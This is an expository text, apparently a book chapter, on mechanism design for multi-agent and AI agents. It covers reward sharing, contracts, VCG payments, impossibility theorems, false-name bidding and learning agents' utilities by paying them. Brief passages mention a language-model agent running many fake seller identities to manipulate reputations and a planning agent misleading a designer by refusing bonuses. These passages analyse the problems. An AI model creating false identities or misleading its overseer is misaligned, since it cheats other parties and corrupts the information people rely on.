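A contract based on actions has to specify what counts as defection, which can be difficult in a complicated environment. Agents can instead agree beforehand to give each other fixed shares of whatever they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how little they need to share. If each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward $r_i$ and divides the rest equally among the others, agent i ends up with

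$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest s that makes cooperation dominant. It is 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma used here and 3/4 in Willis and colleagues' version, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Dominance is a stricter requirement than the one used to define Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level.

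Sharing equally with everyone can be wasteful. Suppose the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation gives 3 to a single neighbour. An agent then needs to share only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it. The largest fractions the agents can keep are:

| Number of agents in the ring | Sharing equally with everyone | Sharing only with the neighbour who helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
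| 3 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The fractions for ten agents come from the same calculation as the other fractions. If each agent's cooperation instead divides the 3 among all the other agents, targeting doesn't help, and ten agents can again keep only 1/4 each.

For less regular games, Willis and colleagues find the best shares by linear programming. The program maximises the smallest fraction that any agent keeps, while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting after the transfers, whatever the others do. This requires one constraint for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions, which makes $n2^{n-1}$ constraints, or about 10 million for 20 agents.

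Unequal shares can also assign different roles to the agents. In one game with three agents, the group does best if exactly two cooperate. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it can't make one particular agent the defector. If the agents agree beforehand which one will defect, unequal shares can make that outcome dominant, but at least one agent can then keep no more than 3/11 of its own reward.

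Signing a contract is not always in an agent's interest. In the game of chicken, an agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 4 if it alone defects. If it is confident the other will cooperate even without a contract, it expects 4 without one and 3 with one, so it refuses to sign. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem if both agents expect defection without a contract.

Reward sharing also can't resolve the stag hunt used here, because a hunter who switches to stag alone lowers welfare, which is also why adding αW fails. (Willis and colleagues' stag hunt avoids this problem by giving two hare hunters only 1 each.) A payment that depends on actions does work. If a hare hunter has to pay a lone stag hunter slightly over 3, stag is dominant and the hunters need no outside money.

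### Observation, enforcement and credibility

Every one of these methods needs reliable information and someone who can be held to a promise:

| Method | Who pays | What must be observable | Whose commitment must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-implementation | Designer | Every agent's action | The designer's |
| Steering | Designer | Actions in every round, and in some sequential games whole strategies | The designer's, in every round |
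| Separate promises | Agents | Every agent's action | Each promising agent's |
| Joint contracts | Agents | Departures from the agreed behaviour | Every signatory's |
| Reward sharing | Agents | Every agent's reward | Every signatory's |

Observing actions isn't enough if the target equilibrium involves randomising. If an agent is supposed to choose each action half the time, the designer can't tell from a single choice whether it did so. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that a system administrator who runs programs submitted by users could inspect the code. Otherwise, the designer can draw the actions at random, recommend one to each agent, and promise payments that depend on whether the agents comply. Zhang and colleagues prove that learners sometimes can't be steered to a randomised equilibrium without such advice.

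A promise that never comes due is hard to check, because the agents have no record of past payments. The designer may need to show that it has the money. If 1,000 pairs of agents play the stag hunt at once, the designer expects to pay nothing, but it would owe slightly over 3,000 if every pair had a lone stag hunter. A designer with less than that in reserve relies on the agents not to doubt the promise. An agent who does doubt it faces the original game, where hare is the safer choice.

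When the agents pay each other, the payments have to be enforced. Willis and colleagues mention courts, smart contracts (blockchain code that makes transfers automatically) and agents that submit programs able to read one another before acting. Enforcement is easier when a defector earns enough from defecting to cover the fine. A lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma earns 3 and owes 2. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag earns 3 but owes slightly more, so the players would have to put down deposits before the hunt.

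## When agents must report their own utilities

The payment schemes so far require the designer to know at least some of the agents' utilities. A designer who doesn't know them can ask, but an agent may gain by lying. Suppose the designer in the prisoner's dilemma fines each defector the amount of harm the other agent claims to suffer. The true harm is 2, but an agent that claims 100 can be sure the other won't defect against it. The lie lowers welfare if the other agent would have gained 2.5 by defecting, since that gain exceeds the harm.

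Economists call an agent's private information its type, and here the type is the agent's utility function. In a direct mechanism, every agent reports a type, and a rule announced in advance turns the reports into an outcome and, where possible, payments. The mechanism is strategy-proof if telling the truth is best for every agent whatever the others report. A weaker requirement, Bayesian incentive compatibility, is that telling the truth maximizes each agent's expected payoff, given its beliefs about the others' types and assuming they are truthful.

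### The revelation principle

A designer could also use rounds of bargaining, sealed bids or rising prices, in which agents never state their utilities. The designer doesn't have to examine each of these procedures separately because, by the revelation principle, a direct mechanism in which agents truthfully report their utilities can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism.

In a first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder pays its own bid, so bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that when two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. In the equivalent direct mechanism, agents report their values and the winner pays half of what it reported. If an agent with value 0.8 reports 0.6, it gets the result of bidding 0.3 in the auction. Its best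 bid in the auction is 0.4, so it does best to report 0.8.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out the general proof, which works the same way. The designer asks agents for their types, works out what each type would have done in the original equilibrium, and applies the outcome those actions would have produced. Lying then amounts to copying another type's behaviour in the original mechanism, which no agent wanted to do. So to prove that no mechanism can reach some goal, one only needs to rule out the truthful direct mechanisms.

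The revelation principle covers only one equilibrium at a time, so the direct mechanism may also have worse ones. Eric Maskin found conditions under which a designer can write rules whose equilibria are all good. The agents must also trust the designer to keep to the rule, because a seller who learns that an item is worth 0.8 to the winner would like to charge more than the 0.4 that the rule sets.

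### Groves payments

If the designer can pay and charge the agents, it can make truth dominant by building the externality payment from reported utilities. Write $\hat u_j$ for the utility function that agent j reports. The designer chooses the outcome $o^*$ with the highest total reported utility and pays agent i

$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(o^*) + h_i,$$

where $h_i$ depends only on the other agents' reports. Agent i ends up with

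$$u_i(o^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(o^*) + h_i.$$

The agent can't affect $h_i$, so it wants the outcome that maximises its own true utility plus the others' reported utilities. If it reports truthfully, the designer picks that outcome, so no lie can do better, even if the other agents are lying.

The usual choice of $h_i$ is minus the highest total utility the others could have had without agent i, so each agent pays for the harm its presence does to the rest. This version is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. With a single item for sale, it is the second-price auction, because the winner deprives the second-highest bidder of the item.

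*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two goods, which could be a morning and an afternoon slot on a computer. Agent A values the morning slot at 7, agent C values the afternoon slot at 7, and agent B values the two together at 12 but has no use for only one. The slots go to A and C, for a total value of 14. Without A, B would get both slots, and the others' total value would be 12. With A present, their total is 7, so A pays the difference, 5. C also pays 5 by the same calculation, and B pays nothing.

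Truthful reporting may be a dominant strategy without being easy to recognise as one. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that whether language models bid truthfully in a sealed-bid VCG auction depends on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses Shengwu Li's "obviously strategy-proof" mechanisms, in which an agent can see that truth is best without complicated reasoning about what might have happened. In a rising-price auction, for instance, a bidder only has to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to the bidder.

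### Choosing without payments

This result depends on payments. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose an outcome from the agents' rankings alone. If at least three outcomes are possible, the agents may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance, then the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one agent always gets its favourite.

For example, three agents vote on sites X, Y and Z, and ties go to X. Their favourites are X, Y and Z respectively, so truthful votes produce a tie and X wins. If the third agent prefers Y to X, it does better by voting for Y, which then wins with two votes.

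The theorem needs each of its assumptions. With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof. With any number of outcomes, drawing an agent by lot and choosing its favourite is also strategy-proof, though the other agents may hate the result. The theorem also doesn't apply if the designer can rule out some rankings in advance. In the influencers' game described earlier, influencers exaggerate because the receiver averages their positions. Suppose instead that three influencers want the receiver at 1, 2 and 6, and the receiver takes the middle position. If they report truthfully, the receiver ends up at 2, which is what the second influencer wants. The influencer with target 6 could move the receiver only by claiming a position below 2, which would take the receiver further from 6. The influencer with target 1 could move the receiver only by claiming a position above 2, which would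 take the receiver further from 1, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

Agents that swap goods without money face similar limits. *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems* (Song, 2026) covers exchanges in which agents can also invite their contacts to join, and so control the size of the market. Song and colleagues proved that truthful reporting is then incompatible with the usual standards of stability and Pareto optimality, and designed a mechanism that meets weaker versions of both.

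### Balancing the budget

In the example with two computer slots, the designer collects 10. Sharing this money among the agents according to their reports would change their incentives, and discarding it would be wasteful. Laffont and Green (1977) showed in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that the Groves mechanisms are the only efficient and strategy-proof ones, so the designer cannot in general avoid this problem by choosing another mechanism with both properties. Their proof allowed for every possible utility function. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to smaller sets of utility functions if they are smoothly connected, as any convex set is.

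Groves payments don't add up to zero for the same reason that the two robots' rewards couldn't add up to Φ while also having Φ as an exact potential. With two agents, each gets the highest attainable welfare, $W^*$, plus a term that depends only on the other's report. If the payments added up to zero, $W^*$ would have to be a function of one report plus a function of the other.

This is impossible if two agents compete for one slot that each may value at anything from 0 to 1. The total of $W^*$ over the two cases where both values are 0 or both are 1 would have to equal its total over the two cases where one value is 1 and the other is 0, but the first total is 1 and the second is 2.

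The designer can still return most of the money. Suppose n agents compete for one slot in a second-price auction, and the designer pays each agent 1/n of the second-highest bid among the other agents. An agent can't influence its own rebate, so reporting truthfully remains a dominant strategy. The two highest bidders each get at most 1/n of the auction price, and every other agent gets exactly 1/n of it. The rebates therefore never exceed the price, and they return at least (n − 2)/n of it, or 80% with ten agents.

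Full balance is possible if the designer settles for Bayesian incentive compatibility. A mechanism by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet pays each agent the others' expected total utility, given that agent's report. This payment doesn't depend on the others' reports, so they can fund it without changing their own incentives. But an agent that already knows its type may expect to lose by taking part, so participation must be compulsory.

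Voluntary participation is especially damaging when agents share the cost of something that benefits them all. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a proof that if every agent must consent, the chance of funding such a project tends to zero as the number of agents grows. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where everyone had to agree.

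### A buyer and a seller

Voluntary participation also causes problems in the simplest kind of trade. A buyer values an item at v, and parting with it costs the seller c. Each knows only its own number, and v and c are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An efficient mechanism would make them trade whenever v exceeds c, for an average gain of 1/6 per meeting, including meetings without a trade.

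Under VCG, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller gets 0.8, and the designer has to add 0.5. Each agent gains 0.5, which is the whole gain from the trade, and the designer's subsidy equals that gain. The average subsidy is therefore 1/6 per meeting.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that a mechanism for trade between a buyer and a seller needs a subsidy if it is efficient, voluntary and Bayesian incentive-compatible. They assumed that both agents are risk-neutral, that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and that the possible values and costs fill overlapping intervals.

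A buyer can always imitate one with a slightly lower value, so its expected payoff must rise with its value at a rate equal to its probability of trading. Letting buyers with value v trade more often therefore raises the payoffs of all buyers with higher values, who in the uniform case are a fraction 1 − v of buyers. Likewise, letting sellers with cost c trade more often raises the payoffs of all sellers with lower costs, who are a fraction c of sellers. On average, the agents must therefore keep at least 1 − v + c per trade, but the trade produces only v − c. Without a subsidy, v − c must average at least 1/2 among the trades that take place.

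If the agents trade whenever v exceeds c, the average value of v − c per trade is only 1/3. The agents must keep 2/3 per trade, so someone else must pay the other 1/3. Trade happens half the time, so the smallest possible subsidy averages 1/6 per meeting, which is the same subsidy VCG requires.

If the agents trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, the average gap rises to 1/2 and no subsidy is needed. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no unsubsidised mechanism produces a larger total gain. The agents can achieve this gain by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 whenever a trade is possible. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the buyer bids about 0.62 and the seller asks for 0.45, so they trade at about 0.53.

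| Mechanism | When they trade | Average gain | Share of the possible gain | Designer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | v above c | 1/6 | 100% | pays 1/6 |
| Split the difference | v at least 1/4 above c | 9/64 | 84% | 0 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v above 1/2, c below 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% | 0 |
| Broker that maximises its profit | v at least 1/2 above c | 1/12 | 50% | earns 1/24 |

Splitting the difference misses 7/16 of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Splitting the difference also has infinitely many other equilibria, some of which produce no gain. The last row shows the risk of letting a platform write the rules for its own benefit, since a broker that controls the only channel for trade earns most by blocking many worthwhile trades.

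The theorem fails without its assumptions. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Correlation between the agents' information can also change the result, according to the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*.

### Wrong beliefs and shared information

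The split-the-difference equilibrium also depends on what the agents believe about each other. If they bid as if values and costs were uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, but the buyer's value is actually never more than 0.2 above the seller's cost, they will never trade. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris object that the field assumes too much common knowledge of this kind, and ask what a designer can achieve whatever the agents believe.

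A mechanism clearly passes this test if truth is best for each agent whatever the others' types are, as long as the others report truthfully. Bergemann and Morris show that in some settings, including those with unrestricted monetary payments, a designer who wants robustness to all beliefs can do no better than such a mechanism. This result can fail when the budget has to balance. For the buyer and seller, a fixed price is robust because neither agent needs any beliefs to decide whether to accept it. The designer's beliefs still matter, since a badly chosen price prevents most of the trades.

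VCG also assumes that each agent knows its own utility. Suppose agent 1 has tested a dataset and agent 2 hasn't. If the data are good, they are worth 5 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2. If they are bad, they are worth 1 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. Good data should therefore go to agent 2 and bad data to agent 1. To stop agent 1 from calling good data bad, the designer has to pay it at least 5 more for reporting "good" than for "bad". To stop it from calling bad data good, the designer can pay it at most 1 more. No payments based on the report alone can do both. If the designer can later measure how much agent 2 benefits, it can pay agent 1 that amount, and agent 1 then does best by reporting honestly in both cases.

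Maskin showed that under certain conditions, a rising-price auction gives the item to the agent that values it most, even if each agent's value depends on the others' information. But Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu found that when an agent's information has several dimensions, in general no incentive-compatible mechanism can guarantee this.

### Collusion and false names

Strategy-proofness protects only against agents that lie separately. Under VCG, a buyer that claims a value of 1 and a seller that claims a cost of 0 will trade, and the designer will pay them a subsidy of 1, whatever the item is worth. If one company owns both agents, it can repeat this as often as the designer allows.

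One agent can also pose as several. Return to the two computer slots, and suppose that one agent values each at 7 and both at 14, while a rival still values the pair at 12. Yokoo and colleagues show that the agent saves money by bidding under two names, one for each slot. Higher bids, which are the agent's lies about its value, save even more:

| The agent's bids | Payment under each name | Total payment |
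|---|---|---|
| 14 for both slots, under one name | 12 | 12 |
| 7 for each slot, under two names | 5 | 10 |
| 9 for each slot, under two names | 3 | 6 |
| 12 for each slot, under two names | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays nothing in the last row because each name's bid would beat the rival on its own, so neither name is charged for the rival's loss. Even an agent that values each slot at only 1 could take both for free this way, and welfare would fall from 12 to 2. However, it would risk a large bill if another bidder wanted a single slot. Two separate agents could do the same by agreement.

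Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles of goods can be both efficient and proof against false names. In their argument, applied to the numbers above, agents A and C want one slot each. Either would still win with a report just above 5, so a truthful mechanism can't charge it more than about 5. An agent that wants both slots could pose as A and C, so the mechanism can't charge it more than about 10 for the pair. An agent that values the pair at 11 should lose to the rival, which values it at 12, but it can get both slots for about 10 by claiming to value each at 7.

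VCG is safe when each extra bidder adds less to total value the more bidders are already present. This condition holds for identical units, such as hours on interchangeable machines, if no agent values an additional unit more than the one before. The condition fails in the example with agents A, B and C, because adding C to B alone does not raise the best total value, but adding C to A and B raises it from 12 to 14.

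False names are a bigger problem for software than for people, because it is easy to copy an agent or give it a new account. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies one language-model agent running many seller identities in a market, and notes that manipulating reputations is rational when identities are easy to create. According to *AgentValve* (2026), new protocols let agents register and trade without a central operator's permission, and one of them, ERC-8004, lists false identities as a known risk. *AgentValve* proposes a payment authorisation method that limits how much clients can lose to such identities.

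Requiring a deposit or a verified owner for each account would also help, but a fee that only cancels the saving of 2 in the table's second row wouldn't deter an agent that can save 12. The rebates described earlier make the problem worse, since an agent could register copies that bid nothing and collect a rebate for each.

### Whether agents value money alike

Groves payments work only if an agent's payoff is its utility from the outcome plus the money it receives, which economists call quasi-linear utility. An extra dollar is then worth the same to an agent however much it has already spent. Adding up the agents' utilities also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to all of them.

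If each agent values every dollar equally, but some agents value a dollar more than others do, truthfully reporting willingness to pay is still a dominant strategy, but the mechanism maximises total willingness to pay instead of total utility. Suppose a slot gives agent 1 6 units of utility and agent 2 10 units, and a dollar is worth a third of a unit to agent 1 and one unit to agent 2. Agent 1 will pay up to 18 dollars and agent 2 only 10, so agent 1 wins the slot even though agent 2 would get more utility from it.

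A fixed spending limit is more harmful because it can remove the dominant strategy altogether. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to get a fast server if it costs at most 10, otherwise a slow one if that costs at most 10, and otherwise nothing. VCG in effect sets prices from the other agents' reports and gives each agent the option with the largest reported value minus price. To avoid ever paying more than 10 for the fast server, the agent has to report a value of at most 10 for it. Say it reports exactly 10:

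| Price of fast server | Price of slow server | What the user wants | Value to report for the slow server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | Fast | Below 3 |
| 11 | 5 | Slow | Above 5 |

No single report works at both sets of prices, and a lower report for the fast server only narrows the choice in the first case.

Whether AI agents fit the assumption depends on who built them and how. A trading agent trained to maximise profit comes close. An engineer can make a fleet of robots fit by adding payments to their rewards at a fixed rate, but an engineer who writes the rewards seldom needs the robots to report them. A language model that acts for a user never receives the money, and its training and instructions determine how it treats prices. Many ordinary instructions, such as "stay within budget", aren't linear in money.

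VCG also assumes that each agent has one true valuation to report, but a language model may not have one if its answers depend on how the prompt is worded. If two wordings of the same task lead a model to report 5 and 9 for the same slot, the designer can't tell which figure to use. This matters less when the model bids for a firm that knows how much it values the slot. The firm still does best with a truthful report, so it has reason to correct the model's inconsistency.

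Some mechanisms do not require agents to report a full utility function. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a token auction in which several parties' language models write one text together. Each party submits its preferred probabilities for the next word or word fragment, along with a single bid, and the mechanism combines the probabilities and sets payments. The mechanism assumes only that a party prefers one result to another when the first is clearly closer to its own probabilities.

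### Large markets and approximate efficiency

The impossibility theorems rule out a perfect mechanism, but the losses can be small. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the designer can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy without a subsidy by giving up the least valuable trade. The designer pairs buyers, ranked from the highest value down, with sellers, ranked from the lowest cost up. If the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost in the first k pairs, the designer excludes the kth pair and lets the k − 1 pairs above it trade. Each buyer who trades pays the excluded buyer's value, and each seller who trades receives the excluded seller's cost.

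No trader sets its own price, and the designer makes a profit because the excluded buyer's value is above the excluded seller's cost. The market loses only the smallest of the k gains from trade, so it loses at most 1/k of the total, or 10% with ten worthwhile trades. With one buyer and one seller, this rule would prevent all trade.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many other results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Having more traders helps with private goods, such as computing time, because each trader then has little effect on the price. When agents must jointly fund something they all use, having more agents often makes the problem worse, because each agent's contribution has less effect on whether the project goes ahead.

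Designers can also train a neural network on a sample of likely values to choose allocations and payments, usually to raise the seller's revenue. In one approach, training penalises any gain that bidders could make by lying. This makes the gain small but not necessarily zero, and Garrido-Merchán lists learned mechanisms of this kind as having no exact guarantee.

Menus can make truthful reporting an exactly dominant strategy. For each agent, a neural network uses only the other agents' reports to generate a list of bundles with prices, and the agent gets the bundle that is best according to its own report. GemNet and BundleFlow, both cited in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), learn menus for auctions. With several bidders, the menus must also never give the same item to two of them.

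The guarantee of truthfulness assumes that each bidder has one identity and a payoff that is linear in money, no matter how well the network learns its menus. Revenue depends on whether real bidders resemble the training sample. If the designer trains the network on bids from last year's agents and their owners then replace them with new models, truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy, but the prices may be far from those that maximize revenue.

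## When utilities must be inferred from behaviour

A designer who can't rely on agents' reports can watch what they do instead, but watching alone may reveal very little. If two agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, the designer can tell that they prefer defection, but not whether a bonus of 0.1 or 10 would make them cooperate. The designer can find out by varying the bonus and seeing when they switch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, turn this idea into a procedure that works on any no-regret learners.

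In their model, the designer knows who the agents are and what actions they can take, but knows only that their utilities lie between 0 and 1. In each round, it sets a non-negative payment for each of an agent's actions, may send each agent a signal, and then sees what they all do.

### Why a binary search fails

The obvious way to find out what an agent gains by defecting is a binary search. The designer offers a bonus for cooperating, raises it if the agent still defects, and lowers it if the agent cooperates, halving the remaining range each time. The search should end at a bonus of 1, which is what a defector gains.

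Inferring an agent's utilities from its response to a bonus fails when the agent remembers past payoffs. Many learning methods favour the action with the highest accumulated payoff. If defection pays 1 more than cooperation per round, it is 100 ahead after 100 rounds without a bonus. If the designer then offers 1.5 for cooperating, cooperation catches up by only 0.5 per round, so the agent keeps defecting for about 200 more rounds. A designer who tests the bonus for 100 rounds would wrongly conclude that 1.5 is too little. The agent still counts as a no-regret learner, because defection remains the best fixed action over its whole history until round 300.

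Agents can also build up slack. Suppose the designer alternates between high and low bonuses, and the agent switches actions at the right moments and earns 50 more than either fixed action would have. It could then choose the wrong action for 50 rounds, losing 1 each time, and still have no regret. The designer could learn nothing about the agent's utility from its behaviour in those rounds.

### Payments that cancel the agent's utility

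In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the designer plays a zero-sum game against the agent. The payments for the agent's actions must lie between 0 and 2 and average 1, and the designer tries to minimise the agent's total payoff. Its best choice is to make every action equally good by cancelling the differences in utility, because otherwise the agent would pick the better actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a defector gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The cancelling payments are 1.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so either action brings a total of 1.5. The payments differ by 1, which is the agent's gain from defecting without them.

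The designer finds these payments by trial and error. It starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the others to keep the average at 1. The designer needs to observe only the agent's choices, not its utility. An agent that remembers past rounds will keep defecting for a while after the payment for defection has dropped below 0.5, then switch, and the payments will swing back. The designer therefore uses each action's average payment over all rounds, not its last one.

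To see why the average is reliable, subtract a constant from the agent's utility u so that it averages zero over its actions. The payments 1 − u would then hold the agent to exactly 1 in every round. Let $\bar p(a)$ be the average payment for action a over T rounds, $C\sqrt{T}$ a limit on the agent's regret, and $R_0$ the designer's own regret in the zero-sum game. Then for every action,

$$u(a) + \bar p(a) \;\le\; \text{agent's average payoff} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{R_0}{T} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

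The first step holds because the agent has little regret, and the second because the designer does. So no action's total can be far above 1. The totals average exactly 1 over the actions, so none can be far below it either, and $\bar p$ must be close to 1 − u. The agent's memory doesn't matter, because the argument uses only totals over the whole period.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an agent with m actions, the number of rounds needed for a precision of ε grows as $(m^3 + C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$. With two actions and C = 1, the argument above gives an error below 0.1 after about 600 rounds and below 0.01 after about 60,000.

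### Several agents

With several agents, one agent's utility from an action can depend on what the others do. The designer therefore studies one agent at a time. It pays each of the others 2 for playing a particular action, which is enough to outweigh any difference in utility, and runs the search procedure on the remaining agent. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions and for every agent. For the prisoner's dilemma, it runs the procedure four times.

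The signals keep these searches separate. An agent gets one signal when the designer is studying it, and otherwise a signal that names the action it should play. Zhang and colleagues assume that, for each signal, an agent has little regret over the rounds in which it receives that signal. Without signals, an agent could build up slack in its regret while the designer studied the others, and its behaviour would then be uninformative for a long time.

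The number of rounds is at most a polynomial in the number of outcomes, M, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. If the utilities have no structure, any method needs many rounds for a large game, because the designer observes only one outcome per round, which carries limited information. By Zhang and colleagues' counting argument, learning every gain from switching actions with an error of at most 0.1 can take about 7 billion rounds for ten agents with ten actions each.

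The binary search does work if agents treat every test as a new situation. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, give each test its own label, or context, and assume that agents keep a separate memory for each one. They test two payments at a time because an agent may behave inconsistently when a payment almost exactly offsets what it gives up by choosing an action. Suppose the designer knows that this loss is between 0 and 1, and the true figure is 0.3. A payment of 0.25 may produce no clear result, but a payment of 0.75 makes the agent choose the action in at least three-quarters of the rounds, which rules out the top of the range. With one agent, each pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a sixth.

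Zhang and colleagues considered a binary search with signals, but estimated that it would multiply the number of rounds by log(1/ε). Yorulmaz and Başar avoid this factor because the early, rough tests can be short. For several agents, their bound is linear in M, whereas Zhang and colleagues' bound includes an M³ term. However, an agent that recognises the same game behind a new label may carry its history over, which would bring back the original problem.

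Learning utilities also requires paying the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues' method pays about 3 per round, roughly 1 to the agent under study and 2 to the other. They prove that in the worst case the minimum total payment grows with the number of rounds. In their example, one agent earns 1 from an action that makes every outcome worth 0 to the others. The designer must pay that agent at least 1 in each round to learn anything about the others in that round.

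### Steering with inferred utilities

Once the designer has estimated the utilities, it can steer the agents as if it knew them, provided it raises its payments to allow for error. Zhang and colleagues assume that the designer has its own utility for each outcome and wants to maximize the average of that utility minus its payments. It computes the best plan for the estimated game, privately recommends an action to each agent, and pays those that comply. If each utility is off by at most ε, an agent could gain up to 2ε more by disobeying than the estimates imply, so the designer adds slightly more than 2ε to each agent's payment for complying.

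Unlike the steering method described earlier, this one allows payments that never stop. Suppose the designer gets 5 when both agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and nothing otherwise. After paying each agent the usual amount of about 1 per round, the designer keeps about 3. If mutual cooperation were worth only 1.5 to the designer, it would do best to pay nothing and let the agents defect.

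The gap between the designer's average result and that of the best plan shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate as in the earlier method. Against some no-regret learners, even a designer who knew every utility from the start could not beat the best plan in the long run. Starting without knowing the utilities therefore has no lasting effect on the average, although the designer never recovers what it spent on learning them.

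The guarantee requires the game to stay the same throughout. The designer must also see everyone's actions and be able to make each agent's payment depend on what the others do and on the recommendations they received. Yorulmaz and Başar relax the requirement to see everyone's actions for games with several moves, where their designer sees only the moves made in each round of play. Their agents approach the designer's best equilibrium at the same $T^{-1/4}$ rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but the average payment shrinks more slowly, as $T^{-1/8}$.

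Both methods also assume that agents don't try to mislead the designer. To make the designer think it needs a bonus of 2 for cooperating, an agent that plans ahead could refuse a bonus of 1.5. The no-regret assumption limits this, because the agent loses 0.5 each time it refuses. If its regret over a million rounds can't exceed 1,000, it can keep refusing for at most about 2,000 rounds, provided its regret wasn't already negative. That could still be long enough to distort a short learning phase. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies the harder case of a forward-looking agent with private information, where the designer sees neither the agent's reward function nor the rewards it receives.

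### What behaviour cannot reveal

These methods find utilities only up to strategic equivalence, because an agent's nonstrategic term doesn't show in its choices. The missing term can reverse the ranking of outcomes. Take the prisoner's dilemma and subtract 3 from each agent's payoff whenever the other cooperates:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

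Defecting still gains an agent 1, whatever the other does, and the agents would respond to any bonus or fine as before. But welfare is now 2 when both defect and −2 when both cooperate. Paying the agents to cooperate would raise welfare by 2 in the original game and lower it by 4 in this one.

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 in both games, but it changes the other agent's payoff by b, which is 2 in the original game and −1 in the new one. For example, cooperating might mean sending the other agent a message that takes effort to write. Both agents would be better off with more messages if the messages are useful, and with fewer if they are spam. An observer who sees that neither agent sends messages learns that sending them lowers the sender's payoff, but not whether they are useful. Cooperation raises welfare only if b is above 1, and b does not affect the agents' choices.

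The same problem arises in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem of Candogan and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that nonstrategic terms alone can determine whether a game's pure equilibria are Pareto optimal, so a designer who observes agents at an equilibrium can't conclude from their behaviour that anything is wrong.

The inferred utilities are incomplete, and summing them to measure welfare would be a serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues' procedure returns utilities whose average over an agent's own actions is the same whatever the other agents do. In the original prisoner's dilemma, each agent's estimated utility therefore depends only on its own action and is 1 higher for defecting than for cooperating. The sum is highest when both defect, so a designer who maximised it would steer the agents to the worst outcome.

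### Offers to pay for what others do

The designer could try to recover the missing term by letting agents pay for each other's actions. Each agent's choice of offer then partly determines what the other does. An agent would pay up to 2 for the other's cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma, but up to 1 for the other's defection in the altered version.

Actual offers will often be lower than these amounts. To make the other agent cooperate, an agent needs to offer only slightly more than 1, whether the cooperation is worth 2 or 10 to it. With two agents, these offers still show whether cooperation raises welfare, because an agent that offers more than 1 must value the cooperation at more than 1. With more agents, offers can fail to show a real benefit. If an agent's cooperation costs it 1 and gives 0.6 to each of two others, it raises welfare by 0.2, but neither beneficiary would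 pay for it alone, and each would prefer the other to pay.

A random price removes agent 1's reason to offer too little. The designer asks agent 1 what agent 2's cooperation is worth to it, then draws a random price between −3 and 3. If the price is below the answer, the designer pays agent 2 enough to cooperate and charges agent 1 the price. Otherwise it lets agent 2 defect and charges nothing. If the price is negative, the designer pays agent 1 to accept agent 2's cooperation. As in a second-price auction, the answer determines whether the deal happens but not its price, so agent 1 does best to answer truthfully, with 2 in the original game and −1 in the altered one.

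The answers can still be wrong for other reasons:

- If the designer will use them to choose a long-term target, agent 1 may exaggerate, because a small loss today could buy many rounds of favourable treatment. Groves payments can correct this, but they bring back the budget and collusion problems described earlier.
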